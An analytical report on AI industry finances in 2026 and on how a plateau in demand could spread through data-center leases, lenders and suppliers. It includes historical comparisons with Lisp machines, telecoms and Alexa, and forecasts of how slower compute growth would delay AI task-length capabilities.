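If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, many other companies would be hurt, because AI developers rent most of the equipment they use. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies buy the chips and construct the buildings, often with borrowed money, and rely on the rent to pay for them. Weaker demand could therefore reduce developers' revenue and then, once landlords and lenders lose confidence, make computing capacity scarcer.

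### What the industry is spending

The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centers. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips (capital expenditure) in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole of 2026. They have given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely that year. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

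Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, about twice as much as a year earlier. It forecasts $130 billion for the current quarter, a 12% increase. But the current quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so weekly sales would rise by only about 4%. Nvidia still expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

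Nvidia's customer mix has become riskier. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products, and smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. The second group's purchases nearly tripled in a year, and its share rose from about 31% to 44%. Many of the smaller cloud companies have no other large business to support them, so they depend on lenders.

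### How much revenue the equipment needs

The owner of a data center has to recover what it cost and earn a return. If equipment costs C, lasts n years and must earn a return of r, the yearly charge is

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

For $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years and earns 10%, this comes to $264 billion a year. Customers have to pay more than that, because electricity, staff and other running costs come out of the same revenue. If 60% of revenue is left after running costs, they must pay about $440 billion a year. The answer depends heavily on both assumptions (all amounts are in billions of dollars a year):

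| Lifetime of equipment | Yearly charge | Revenue needed if 40% is left | If 60% is left | If 80% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 402 | 1,005 | 670 | 503 |
| 5 years | 264 | 659 | 440 | 330 |
| 6 years | 230 | 574 | 383 | 287 |

Google assumes in its accounts that servers last six years and data center buildings last seven to 40. Servers and networking equipment took about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure. With that split and a 20-year life for buildings, the revenue needed at 60% falls to about $317 billion. But a chip can stop being worth running long before it breaks if newer chips do the same work using much less electricity.

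The 60% figure is somewhat generous. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. Some of that paid for electricity and its suppliers' staff, so less than 58% went toward the cost of the equipment.

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion at the end of October, so $440 billion is 3.4 times what their customers were paying. That ratio partly overstates the gap, because hyperscalers also use the equipment for advertising, ordinary cloud services and their own AI products. But the $440 billion covers only one year's spending of $1 trillion. If the companies spent that much every year, by the fifth year customers would be paying for five batches of equipment at once, at a cost of $2.2 trillion a year.

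### Two estimates of the gap

The best-known early estimate came from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). Cahn started with Nvidia's data center sales, which were on track to reach an annual rate of $150 billion at the end of 2024. He doubled that figure to cover the other costs of a data center, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin, which brought the total to $600 billion. Cahn credited the industry with perhaps $100 billion of AI revenue, leaving a gap of $500 billion.

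Today the same steps, applied to about $430 billion a year of data center sales, give a required revenue of $1.7 trillion. In mid-2024 OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $3.4 billion, and Anthropic took in $386 million that year, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing. The required revenue has fallen from about 150 times what the two companies earned then to 13 times what they earn now, but the gap in dollars is more than two and a half times as large. Cahn's total is what the chips must earn over their whole lives, which equals the revenue needed each year only if customers keep buying chips at the same rate.

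Bain & Company estimated in September 2025 that by 2030 the industry would need to invest $500 billion a year, which would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. Even if companies moved all their own computing to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them, Bain expected revenue to fall $800 billion short. The four hyperscalers invested more than $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so spending is years ahead of Bain's schedule, but revenue is not. The present $131 billion would have to almost double every year to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2030. Other companies will earn part of that total, and Bain's assumption that investment takes about a quarter of revenue is cautious for a young industry, but no plausible adjustment closes the gap if revenue stays where it is.

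### How a shortfall would spread

New equity would fall first, because investors who have doubts can wait. Lenders have more complicated arrangements, set by contract. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for five years from a company that exists only for this deal. That company borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages, buys the chips and repays the investors out of Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, a supplier that profits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, must cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

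Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, and its holders are last in line for repayment. The higher rate gives some idea of what nervous lenders would charge. On a five-year loan with equal yearly payments, 8.5% costs only about 8% more a year than 5.75%, so developers could afford the increase. Lenders would do far more damage by refusing to lend. The lenders in this deal hand over the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, which limits what they can lose if Anthropic gets into trouble early. A second deal of this kind, for $36 billion, was preliminary when Forkast described it. If it closes, its terms will measure lenders' confidence more directly than any share price.

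Loans usually come with covenants, conditions the borrower must meet even while it pays on time. Suppose a data center earns $150 million a year after running costs and owes its lenders $100 million a year, and the contract requires earnings of at least 1.3 times the payments. If the tenant negotiates a lower rent and earnings drop 15%, to $127.5 million, the owner can still pay in full but has broken the covenant. The lenders may then be able to demand early repayment or withhold money for the next building, so even a modest fall in demand can stop construction.

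Suppliers have also invested in the developers. Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain milestones, while Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. In November 2025, Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion alongside a $30 billion order for Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Such deals are partly circular, but Amazon's new money could cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's spending commitment, and the rest must come from customers or other investors. The greater danger is that if demand fell, a supplier could lose sales just as its stake lost value, and Broadcom or Google might have to honor guarantees at the same time.

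Nvidia would pass part of the damage on to its suppliers. Its commitments to them rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. Its cost of sales is about $29 billion a quarter, so if those commitments are all for parts and manufacturing, they cover more than three years of sales at the current level.

Postponed data centers would be the last effect of weaker demand to reach model developers, and the one that matters most to them. The data center company TeraWulf is due to hand over about 400 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky to Anthropic during 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If a builder postponed a site like that today, the developer wouldn't feel the effect for a year or more.

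### OpenAI's funding round and the sell-off of December 2026

Around September, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, some investors had cut their commitments while AI shares were falling, and OpenAI had lowered its target to about $20 billion (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). In early December, it was still trying to raise that amount, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The News International, *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface*, 2026).

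OpenAI has enough cash to manage without this particular $20 billion for now, and the money would last only about five months at this year's rate of use. The price that investors are willing to pay matters more, because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. AllMind's records of Anthropic's earlier rounds allow a comparison:

| | Valuation (billions) | Annualized revenue (billions) | Valuation divided by revenue |
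|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 | $5 | 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 | $14 | 27 |
| Anthropic, public offering, November 2026 | about $1,500 | $81 | 19 |
| OpenAI, price sought, December 2026 | $1,250 | $50 | 25 |

OpenAI is asking for a higher valuation per dollar of revenue than Anthropic got, although Anthropic's revenue was still growing in October and OpenAI's was flat. If OpenAI booked its sales the way Anthropic does, its revenue would be nearer $70 billion and its ratio of valuation to revenue about 18. Even then, investors would be paying nearly the same price per dollar of revenue as they did for Anthropic, for a company that has stopped growing, at least for now. Investors began to pull back a month before the press reported the stall. They may have seen OpenAI's figures earlier than the public, or just thought the price too high.

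The *Journal*'s story about the stall appeared late on Thursday, December 3. The next day Nvidia's shares fell 7.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to customers including OpenAI, lost 12%, and that its competitors Nebius and Iren lost 11% each. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

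Nvidia had other problems that day. Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, two weeks after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into possible accounting issues. On Thursday, senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of its chips to China. Investors were also expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, leads with the filing and mentions OpenAI much further down.

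Two earlier episodes suggest that either kind of news could have caused such a fall. On October 9, before Huang's troubles, Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell during the scare over how OpenAI counts its revenue, according to *Nvidia, Oracle und CoreWeave fallen* (2026). International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds* (2026) reports that CoreWeave fell 6.4% in November when Huang resigned (he has since returned), one day after it rallied on its own good results.

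The clearest reaction was in Tokyo, where shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% in early trading on Friday, after the Senate hearing, but finished the day down 7%. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes the swing partly to the *Journal*'s report. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose 4% on the day. Investors seem to have worried more about OpenAI and the suppliers that depend on it than about customers everywhere losing interest in AI, which should have pushed Anthropic's shares down too.

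Falling share prices do not by themselves stop construction. Nvidia's shares had lost over 36% in six months, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang’s Disastrous Testimony*, while its sales kept setting records. Companies like CoreWeave are at greater risk, because a low share price makes it harder to raise money for their next data center.

### Anthropic's commitments

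Anthropic's compute commitments, its contracts to buy or rent capacity in future years, came to about $800 billion in its first public filing and $900.9 billion in an amended version of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Half of that, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts are much easier to leave than others. The terms for the three cloud companies come from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and those for SpaceX from Cape Fear Advisors:

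| Supplier | Commitment | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Not easily. If it spends less, it pays the difference. |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and fails to put it right. If Anthropic spends less, it pays the difference. |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. |
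| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month, to May 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can leave too. |

The minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 31% of the total. About $161 billion more is for five-year leases of Google's chips through Broadcom. Anthropic can hardly drop these leases without defaulting on the rent that its lenders rely on. The SpaceX contract is the obvious one to cancel, and cancelling it would save $15 billion a year.

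These contracts would give Anthropic's suppliers good reason to finish the construction they had started even if Anthropic's sales stopped growing. Amazon's $110 billion is about 19% of the orders its cloud business had in hand at the end of September. But the contracts don't guarantee payment. A customer that runs short of money will ask for easier terms, and a supplier with no other buyer may have to agree.

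For Anthropic, the same contracts are a danger because most of its customers can cut their spending at short notice. The company warns in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning that he saw about a one in ten chance of even slower growth.

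By a rough calculation, Anthropic would take in $344 billion if its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030. Over that period, it would owe $452 billion under its commitments and might spend $85 billion on everything else, slightly above its recent rate of spending. That would leave a shortfall of about $190 billion. Anthropic had $147 billion available before its public offering, which raised another $81 billion, so it could cover the shortfall and start 2031 with less than $40 billion left. If revenue fell by a fifth and stayed there, the money would run out before 2031.

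On these figures, Anthropic could survive a four-year plateau if it bought no compute beyond its contracts and its other costs held steady. Its supply of compute would keep growing, because its commitments rise from $71 billion in the first year to an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. Anthropic would have to pay for this capacity even if customers did not want it, so it could use the excess for research. Weaker demand might therefore give its researchers more computing power for the first few years. But this would use up almost all its reserves, with another $449 billion due after 2030, so Anthropic would probably try to renegotiate long before the money ran out.

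### What softens or delays the effect

The hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction out of other profits, though less comfortably than before. Google's operations brought in about $42 billion of cash in the third quarter, but its capital expenditure was $51 billion. Over the past 12 months the four companies had $62 billion of cash left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier. If their spending rose from about $730 billion this year to $1 trillion in 2027, they would need over $200 billion more from higher profits, borrowing or savings. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says "We can fund this plan", and that may well be true of Amazon. But companies that recently invested surplus cash now have to persuade lenders or shareholders, who will ask about demand.

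Nvidia has more money to spare. It earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It could use money like this to support its customers, but that would tie it more closely to the companies most likely to fail.

State money already reaches developers through sovereign wealth funds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, was one of two lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February. A government loan guarantee would help developers much more, but it looks politically difficult in the United States. OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested one in November 2025 and withdrew the suggestion the same day, and the White House's AI adviser then ruled out a federal bailout.

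Some investors care less about present sales than about what future models might do. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, much of it raised before revenue took off. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute. The borrowing is good evidence that lenders will finance growth they expect, but weaker evidence that they would finance a developer whose growth has stopped. Broadcom and Google also carried much of the risk. Equity investors have become more demanding too. They paid 37 times annualized revenue for Anthropic in September 2025 and 19 times in November 2026, so a stall in growth would now reduce its value by a larger share than a failure to meet long-term hopes would have then.

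### Who would cut first

OpenAI would probably cut spending first among the large developers because it depends on outside money. A year without growth would force it either to raise money on worse terms or to spend less. Its cash gives it time, but it is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has a reason to show smaller losses well before the money runs out. New compute contracts would be the easiest to give up, since its existing ones may be as binding as Anthropic's.

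Anthropic's operations bring in cash, so it could wait longer. It would probably first stop renting expensive short-notice capacity, then drop SpaceX. Falling prices would strain it more than flat usage would, because it would earn less from the same customers while its compute bill kept rising.

A hyperscaler's own laboratory depends on its parent company's willingness to fund it. Google can fund its researchers from advertising revenue for years, and Meta is already doing so. Meta admits that its AI product Muse takes a lot of compute to run, and expects it to become profitable only after a more than tenfold gain in efficiency and much more revenue. Such a laboratory does not have to win over outside investors every few months. But Google or Meta could shrink its AI research and still have a business, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, so a parent that lost faith in the research might make deeper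 cuts. A slump at Anthropic would also hurt Google, which rents capacity to Anthropic, guarantees part of the rent on its data centers and owns a stake in the company. Google might have to cover a competitor's losses just as its own laboratory asked for more chips.

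## Historical cases: what happened when earlier technology booms ran short of demand

Expert systems, long-distance fiber and voice assistants all attracted heavy investment before anyone knew what customers would pay for, and in each case revenue fell short. These cases show what a shortfall can do to companies and research, but not how likely one is, because cloud computing and smartphones also began with heavy spending and found plenty of customers.

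### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The closest precedent for buyers settling for an adequate product comes from AI itself. In the early 1980s, companies began to sell expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing faults. Programmers usually wrote them in Lisp, a language that ordinary computers ran slowly. Two companies founded in 1980, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), built computers specifically to run Lisp. LMI sold about a dozen in its first year at $100,000 each, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on 1980s AI companies.

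Governments added to the boom. Japan planned to spend $500 million over ten years on computers for AI. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that the United States responded with $1 billion over ten years, Europe with $1.5 billion over five and Britain with $500 million. Much of the American money came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose contractors bought Lisp machines.

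The companies' decisions show how much demand they expected. LMI had sales of $10 million in 1984 and had raised $40 million from investors by late 1985. Symbolics signed ten-year office leases in 1986 to make room for growth. At first the market seemed to justify this. Phillips gives its size as $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986, with Symbolics holding 58%, though such figures varied widely between publications. Then Symbolics's sales fell, as figures in Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues' *Symbolics, Inc* show:

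| Fiscal year | Products (millions) | Training, consulting and other services (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 | $12.6 | $114.2 |
| 1987 | $82.1 | $21.6 | $103.7 |
| 1988 | $55.6 | $25.5 | $81.1 |

Product sales fell by 45% in two years, mainly because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had become good enough to run Lisp. Tom Knight, who helped design the original Lisp machine, told Phillips that the Symbolics computer was much better but cost twice as much. Symbolics cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, but revenue still fell. By 1987, almost everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. There were about 7,000, and the editor of an AI newsletter suspected that this was more than the number of experienced Lisp programmers.

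At first sight, buyers seem to have been wrong to choose cheaper workstations over Lisp machines. The head of Symbolics claimed that its machine could make a programmer ten times as productive. If the machine cost $20,000 more than a workstation and lasted four years, a productivity gain of just 10% would have covered the difference for a programmer who cost $50,000 a year.

But a firm also needed computers to run the finished program. If five programmers wrote an expert system for 200 employees, buying better machines for the programmers would cost an extra $100,000. Buying them for everyone would cost an extra $4.1 million and do little for the 200 employees. Graylin and colleagues report that Patrick Winston, who ran the MIT laboratory where the Lisp machine began, thought Symbolics was doomed because it ignored the market for machines to run finished programs. Expert systems also had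 to work with a firm's existing databases, and few computer departments wanted to learn Lisp to connect them.

LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Xerox closed its Lisp business in 1989, Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machines in 1991, and Symbolics went bankrupt in January 1993, still burdened by its leases.

Competition from Sun's adequate workstations only partly explains the decline in Lisp machine sales, because many expert systems were inadequate. Phillips found that firms put very few of them into regular use, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes them as brittle, since a small change in knowledge or working practice could make one obsolete. Disappointment with the software would have hurt sales of Lisp machines even without Sun. Military spending on missile defense, which had paid for many Symbolics machines, also declined around that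 time.

Makers of general-purpose chips also had far more customers than Symbolics, so they could spend more on research and improve faster. Cheap AI models lack that advantage today, because the companies with expensive models have most of the revenue, and open-weight models follow a few months behind. That would change if cheap models took most of the market.

### AI winters and research funding

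An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI. The first came in the 1970s, when governments lost patience with the field. Britain cut its funding after a harsh report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and British AI took about ten years to recover. Accounts differ on how much funding fell in the United States. The roboticist Hans Moravec remembered DARPA cutting contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing", but the National Research Council found that the three main university centers lost little money overall, though robotics suffered.

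The second AI winter followed the Lisp machine collapse, but total funding didn't fall at once. American federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988. The cuts began in particular areas, such as basic AI research at DARPA, where spending fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988 while the agency's applied spending grew.

Expert systems were a main target of DARPA's cuts. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in September 1987, believed they relied on clever programming rather than any general principle of intelligence. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, recounts that Schwartz gave contractors 15 minutes or less to defend their projects. Schwartz refused further support to two companies building general-purpose tools for making expert systems. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, a less authoritative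 source, puts DARPA's expert-system funding at $5.2 million in 1988 and $3 million after the cut. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, later fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

Technical progress continued in some areas. By the end of the DARPA program in 1993, speech recognition systems had exceeded their original goals and could recognize 10,000 words from any speaker. In 1997, Dragon Systems began selling personal computer software that took dictation at normal speaking speed. Other AI methods survived inside ordinary business software, where few customers knew they were using AI. The general expert-system tool was never built, but Roland thinks nobody then knew enough to build one, so more money might not have helped.

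Garvey dates the next AI boom to more than a decade after 1997. The funding cuts can't explain the whole delay, because the new boom relied on neural networks, large amounts of data and far faster computers, which more money for expert systems would not have produced. The winter probably harmed the field most by driving away people who might have tried other ideas.

### Telecoms, 1996 to 2003

Telecoms companies suffered a much bigger bust, even though use of their product never stopped growing. In the late 1990s, almost everyone in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than tenfold a year. Builders laid fiber-optic cable to match. Traffic was in fact doubling once a year, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko noticed at the time, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. Small differences in growth rates compound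 quickly:

| Years from the start | Traffic at tenfold growth a year | Traffic at twofold growth a year | Share of planned capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) estimates that American companies laid some 80 million miles of fiber, and that 85% to 95% of it was unused at the peak of the boom. This share somewhat exaggerates their mistake, because digging up the road costs far more than the fiber, so it makes sense to lay spare strands. Engineers were also finding ways to send many more signals down each strand, which added to the glut without any digging.

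American telecoms companies' capital spending roughly halved, from nearly $120 billion in 2000 to under $60 billion in 2003, according to the trade group USTelecom. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and surviving cable companies lost 90% or more of their peak value. In Europe, mobile operators paid about €50 billion in Germany alone in 2000 for radio licenses to offer mobile internet, which most customers hardly used until smartphones arrived years later. France Télécom owed about €70 billion by 2002 and needed help from the French state.

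By 2003, bandwidth was cheap enough for new companies to send huge amounts of data. Users benefited, but the companies that had built the networks did not. If traffic doubles while the price per unit falls by 60%, revenue drops by 20%. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel cut jobs and research, yet online services kept improving because they could use the capacity already in the ground.

An AI company whose contracts assume very fast growth could fail in the same way without any plateau.

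### Voice assistants

Amazon's Alexa is a better comparison for casual chatbot use. Amazon began selling its Echo speaker at low prices in late 2014, hoping to earn money when people shopped by voice. In 2018 the consultancy OC&C forecast that US voice shopping would reach $40 billion by 2022. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far that year, and that about 90% of those who tried it didn't do so again.

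Households mostly used Alexa to play music, set timers and turn on lights. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing internal documents, that in some years 15% to 25% of new users had stopped using Alexa by their second week. Many others kept using it for years but gave Amazon little extra revenue. Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. The company began cutting jobs in the division in late 2022.

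Thousands of people worked on Alexa, but households kept using it in much the same ways until Amazon rebuilt it around a language model in 2025. Money had not been the main constraint, and the improvement came from a technique other companies had developed for other products.

Alexa shows that a product can keep a huge audience for a decade without earning enough to pay for its own development. The same could happen to chatbots if people used them only for recipes and quick questions. So far the evidence suggests broader use, since OpenAI's records show people trying more kinds of task the longer they remain users.

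### Whether a bust leaves anything useful

Goswami calls the AI boom a "productive bubble" and expects its infrastructure to outlast the companies that pay for it, as fiber did. The classic example is Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, which gave the country the best rail network in the world. Investors lost heavily, and fares never repaid the cost of construction. But fares did cover the cost of running trains, so hardly any of the new lines stood unused.

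For this to happen with AI, the equipment must still be useful when demand catches up. The cases differ in this and in two other ways that affect what a bust does:

| | Life of the main asset | Product during the boom | Who bore, or would bear, the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp machines | A few years | Improved, but general workstations improved faster | Shareholders and venture investors |
| Telecoms | Decades | Each fiber carried much more data | Shareholders and lenders |
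| Voice assistants | A few years for the speakers | Few new uses until 2025 | Amazon |
| AI in 2026 | Several years for chips, decades for buildings | Improves with every model release | Hyperscalers, developers' investors and a growing number of lenders |

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard, told Transformer that AI data centers may have a useful life of only three to five years. Their chips are also poor at most other work. Lisp machines aged in a similar way. By 1999, an ordinary workstation emulating a Symbolics Lisp machine in software was about as fast as the original chips had ever been.

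The telecoms glut took about ten years to absorb. Suppose an AI glut lasted as long, and 65% of spending went on servers and networking equipment, as in Google's recent spending, with the rest going on buildings. If the equipment lasts five years, the buildings last 20, and both lose value evenly, only $17.50 of every $100 would be left after ten years, all of it in buildings. After a two-year glut, $70.50 would be left.

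Greenstein adds that many AI data centers are in places with cheap land and power, too far from users to serve them quickly. This objection is weaker, because the distance would be a problem for live conversation or translation but not for most other uses. One of the article's readers pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT needed about half a second to begin an answer.

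Goswami bases the optimistic case partly on the work of the economist Carlota Perez, who studied how financial bubbles paid for railways and other networks. Perez rejects the comparison because, in her view, railways and the internet opened up markets to other businesses, whereas AI data centers are production capacity, more like "very expensive steel plants". But production capacity can still be useful to its next owner. If a bust came soon, a developer with cash could buy or rent nearly new chips for a fraction of their cost, and its research might speed up for a few years. After that, it would need new chips and someone willing to pay for them.

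Debt made the telecoms bust worse because the companies owed interest whether or not customers came. In July 2026, Goswami compared OpenAI and Anthropic with those companies and treated the hyperscalers as much safer. The comparison fits Anthropic less well now that its operations bring in cash, although its leases resemble debt. Amazon could absorb Alexa's losses for years because its other businesses were profitable. Smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy chips most resemble the fiber builders, but their equipment will wear out much sooner than fiber.

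## Forecasting models: how much slower AI would advance with less money

Earlier busts show that research can slow when money runs short, but not by how much. Estimating the delay requires a formula that relates computing power to what AI models can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives one from trends between 2019 and 2025.

These forecasts measure AI ability by time horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, times them, and estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours,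 though the agent usually finishes much faster.

### From compute growth to longer tasks

The formula starts with training. The horizon Y depends on the compute used to train the model, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

F stands for whatever rule connects the two sides. If researchers find a method that gives the same result with half the compute, A doubles, which helps as much as doubling C. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add up, so

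growth of Y = k × (growth of C + growth of A)

where k is the percentage gain in horizon from a 1% rise in A × C. Growth here means the continuous (logarithmic) rate. Half of threefold growth a year is therefore 1.73-fold growth, because 1.73 × 1.73 = 3.

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which need compute of their own, E. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of research, which comes to

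growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here λ (lambda) describes how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve. If A grows too fast, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, the opposite happens. Growth therefore settles at the rate that keeps the fraction constant:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

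If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, the two parts combine into

growth of Y = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Between 2019 and 2025, horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, so k must have been steady too. If k stays steady, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months and the growth rate of compute then halves. The horizon's doubling time becomes 14 months, and a sixteenfold gain (four doublings) takes 56 months instead of 28. If compute stopped growing, researchers would still find better algorithms, but more and more slowly.

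Whitfill and colleagues put k at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, threefold growth in compute would double the horizon about every eight and a half months, fairly close to the seven months METR measured.

### The test and the forecast

For a fixed algorithm, the formula implies that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same methods to train models of different sizes. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests.

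A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. On the adjusted slope, ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the unadjusted results levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the sample was small, with only two model families.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. Compute would grow at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Agents would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

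Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If growth halves after three years, a milestone that was four years away arrives one year late, while one that was eight years away arrives five years late. The delays get longer if larger models also gain less from each additional doubling of compute. In a version of the forecast that assumes this, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

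The projection was OpenAI's plan for growth and assumed no crash or disappointing year. If the formula is right, a plateau in demand would cause further delay.

### Newer measurements

The horizon has grown much faster recently than in the years before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on which models the trend includes. The last three columns apply the formula to each:

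| Models released | Doubling time | Time for a sixteenfold gain | If compute growth halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 26 months | 52 months | 26 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 17 months | 34 months | 17 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 12 months | 23 months | 12 months |

On the fastest trend, halving compute growth still doubles the wait, but it costs one year instead of more than two.

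METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. With its older task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one of an hour in early 2025. Models crossed the easy range between those dates, so the recent trends probably exaggerate how fast the underlying ability was growing.

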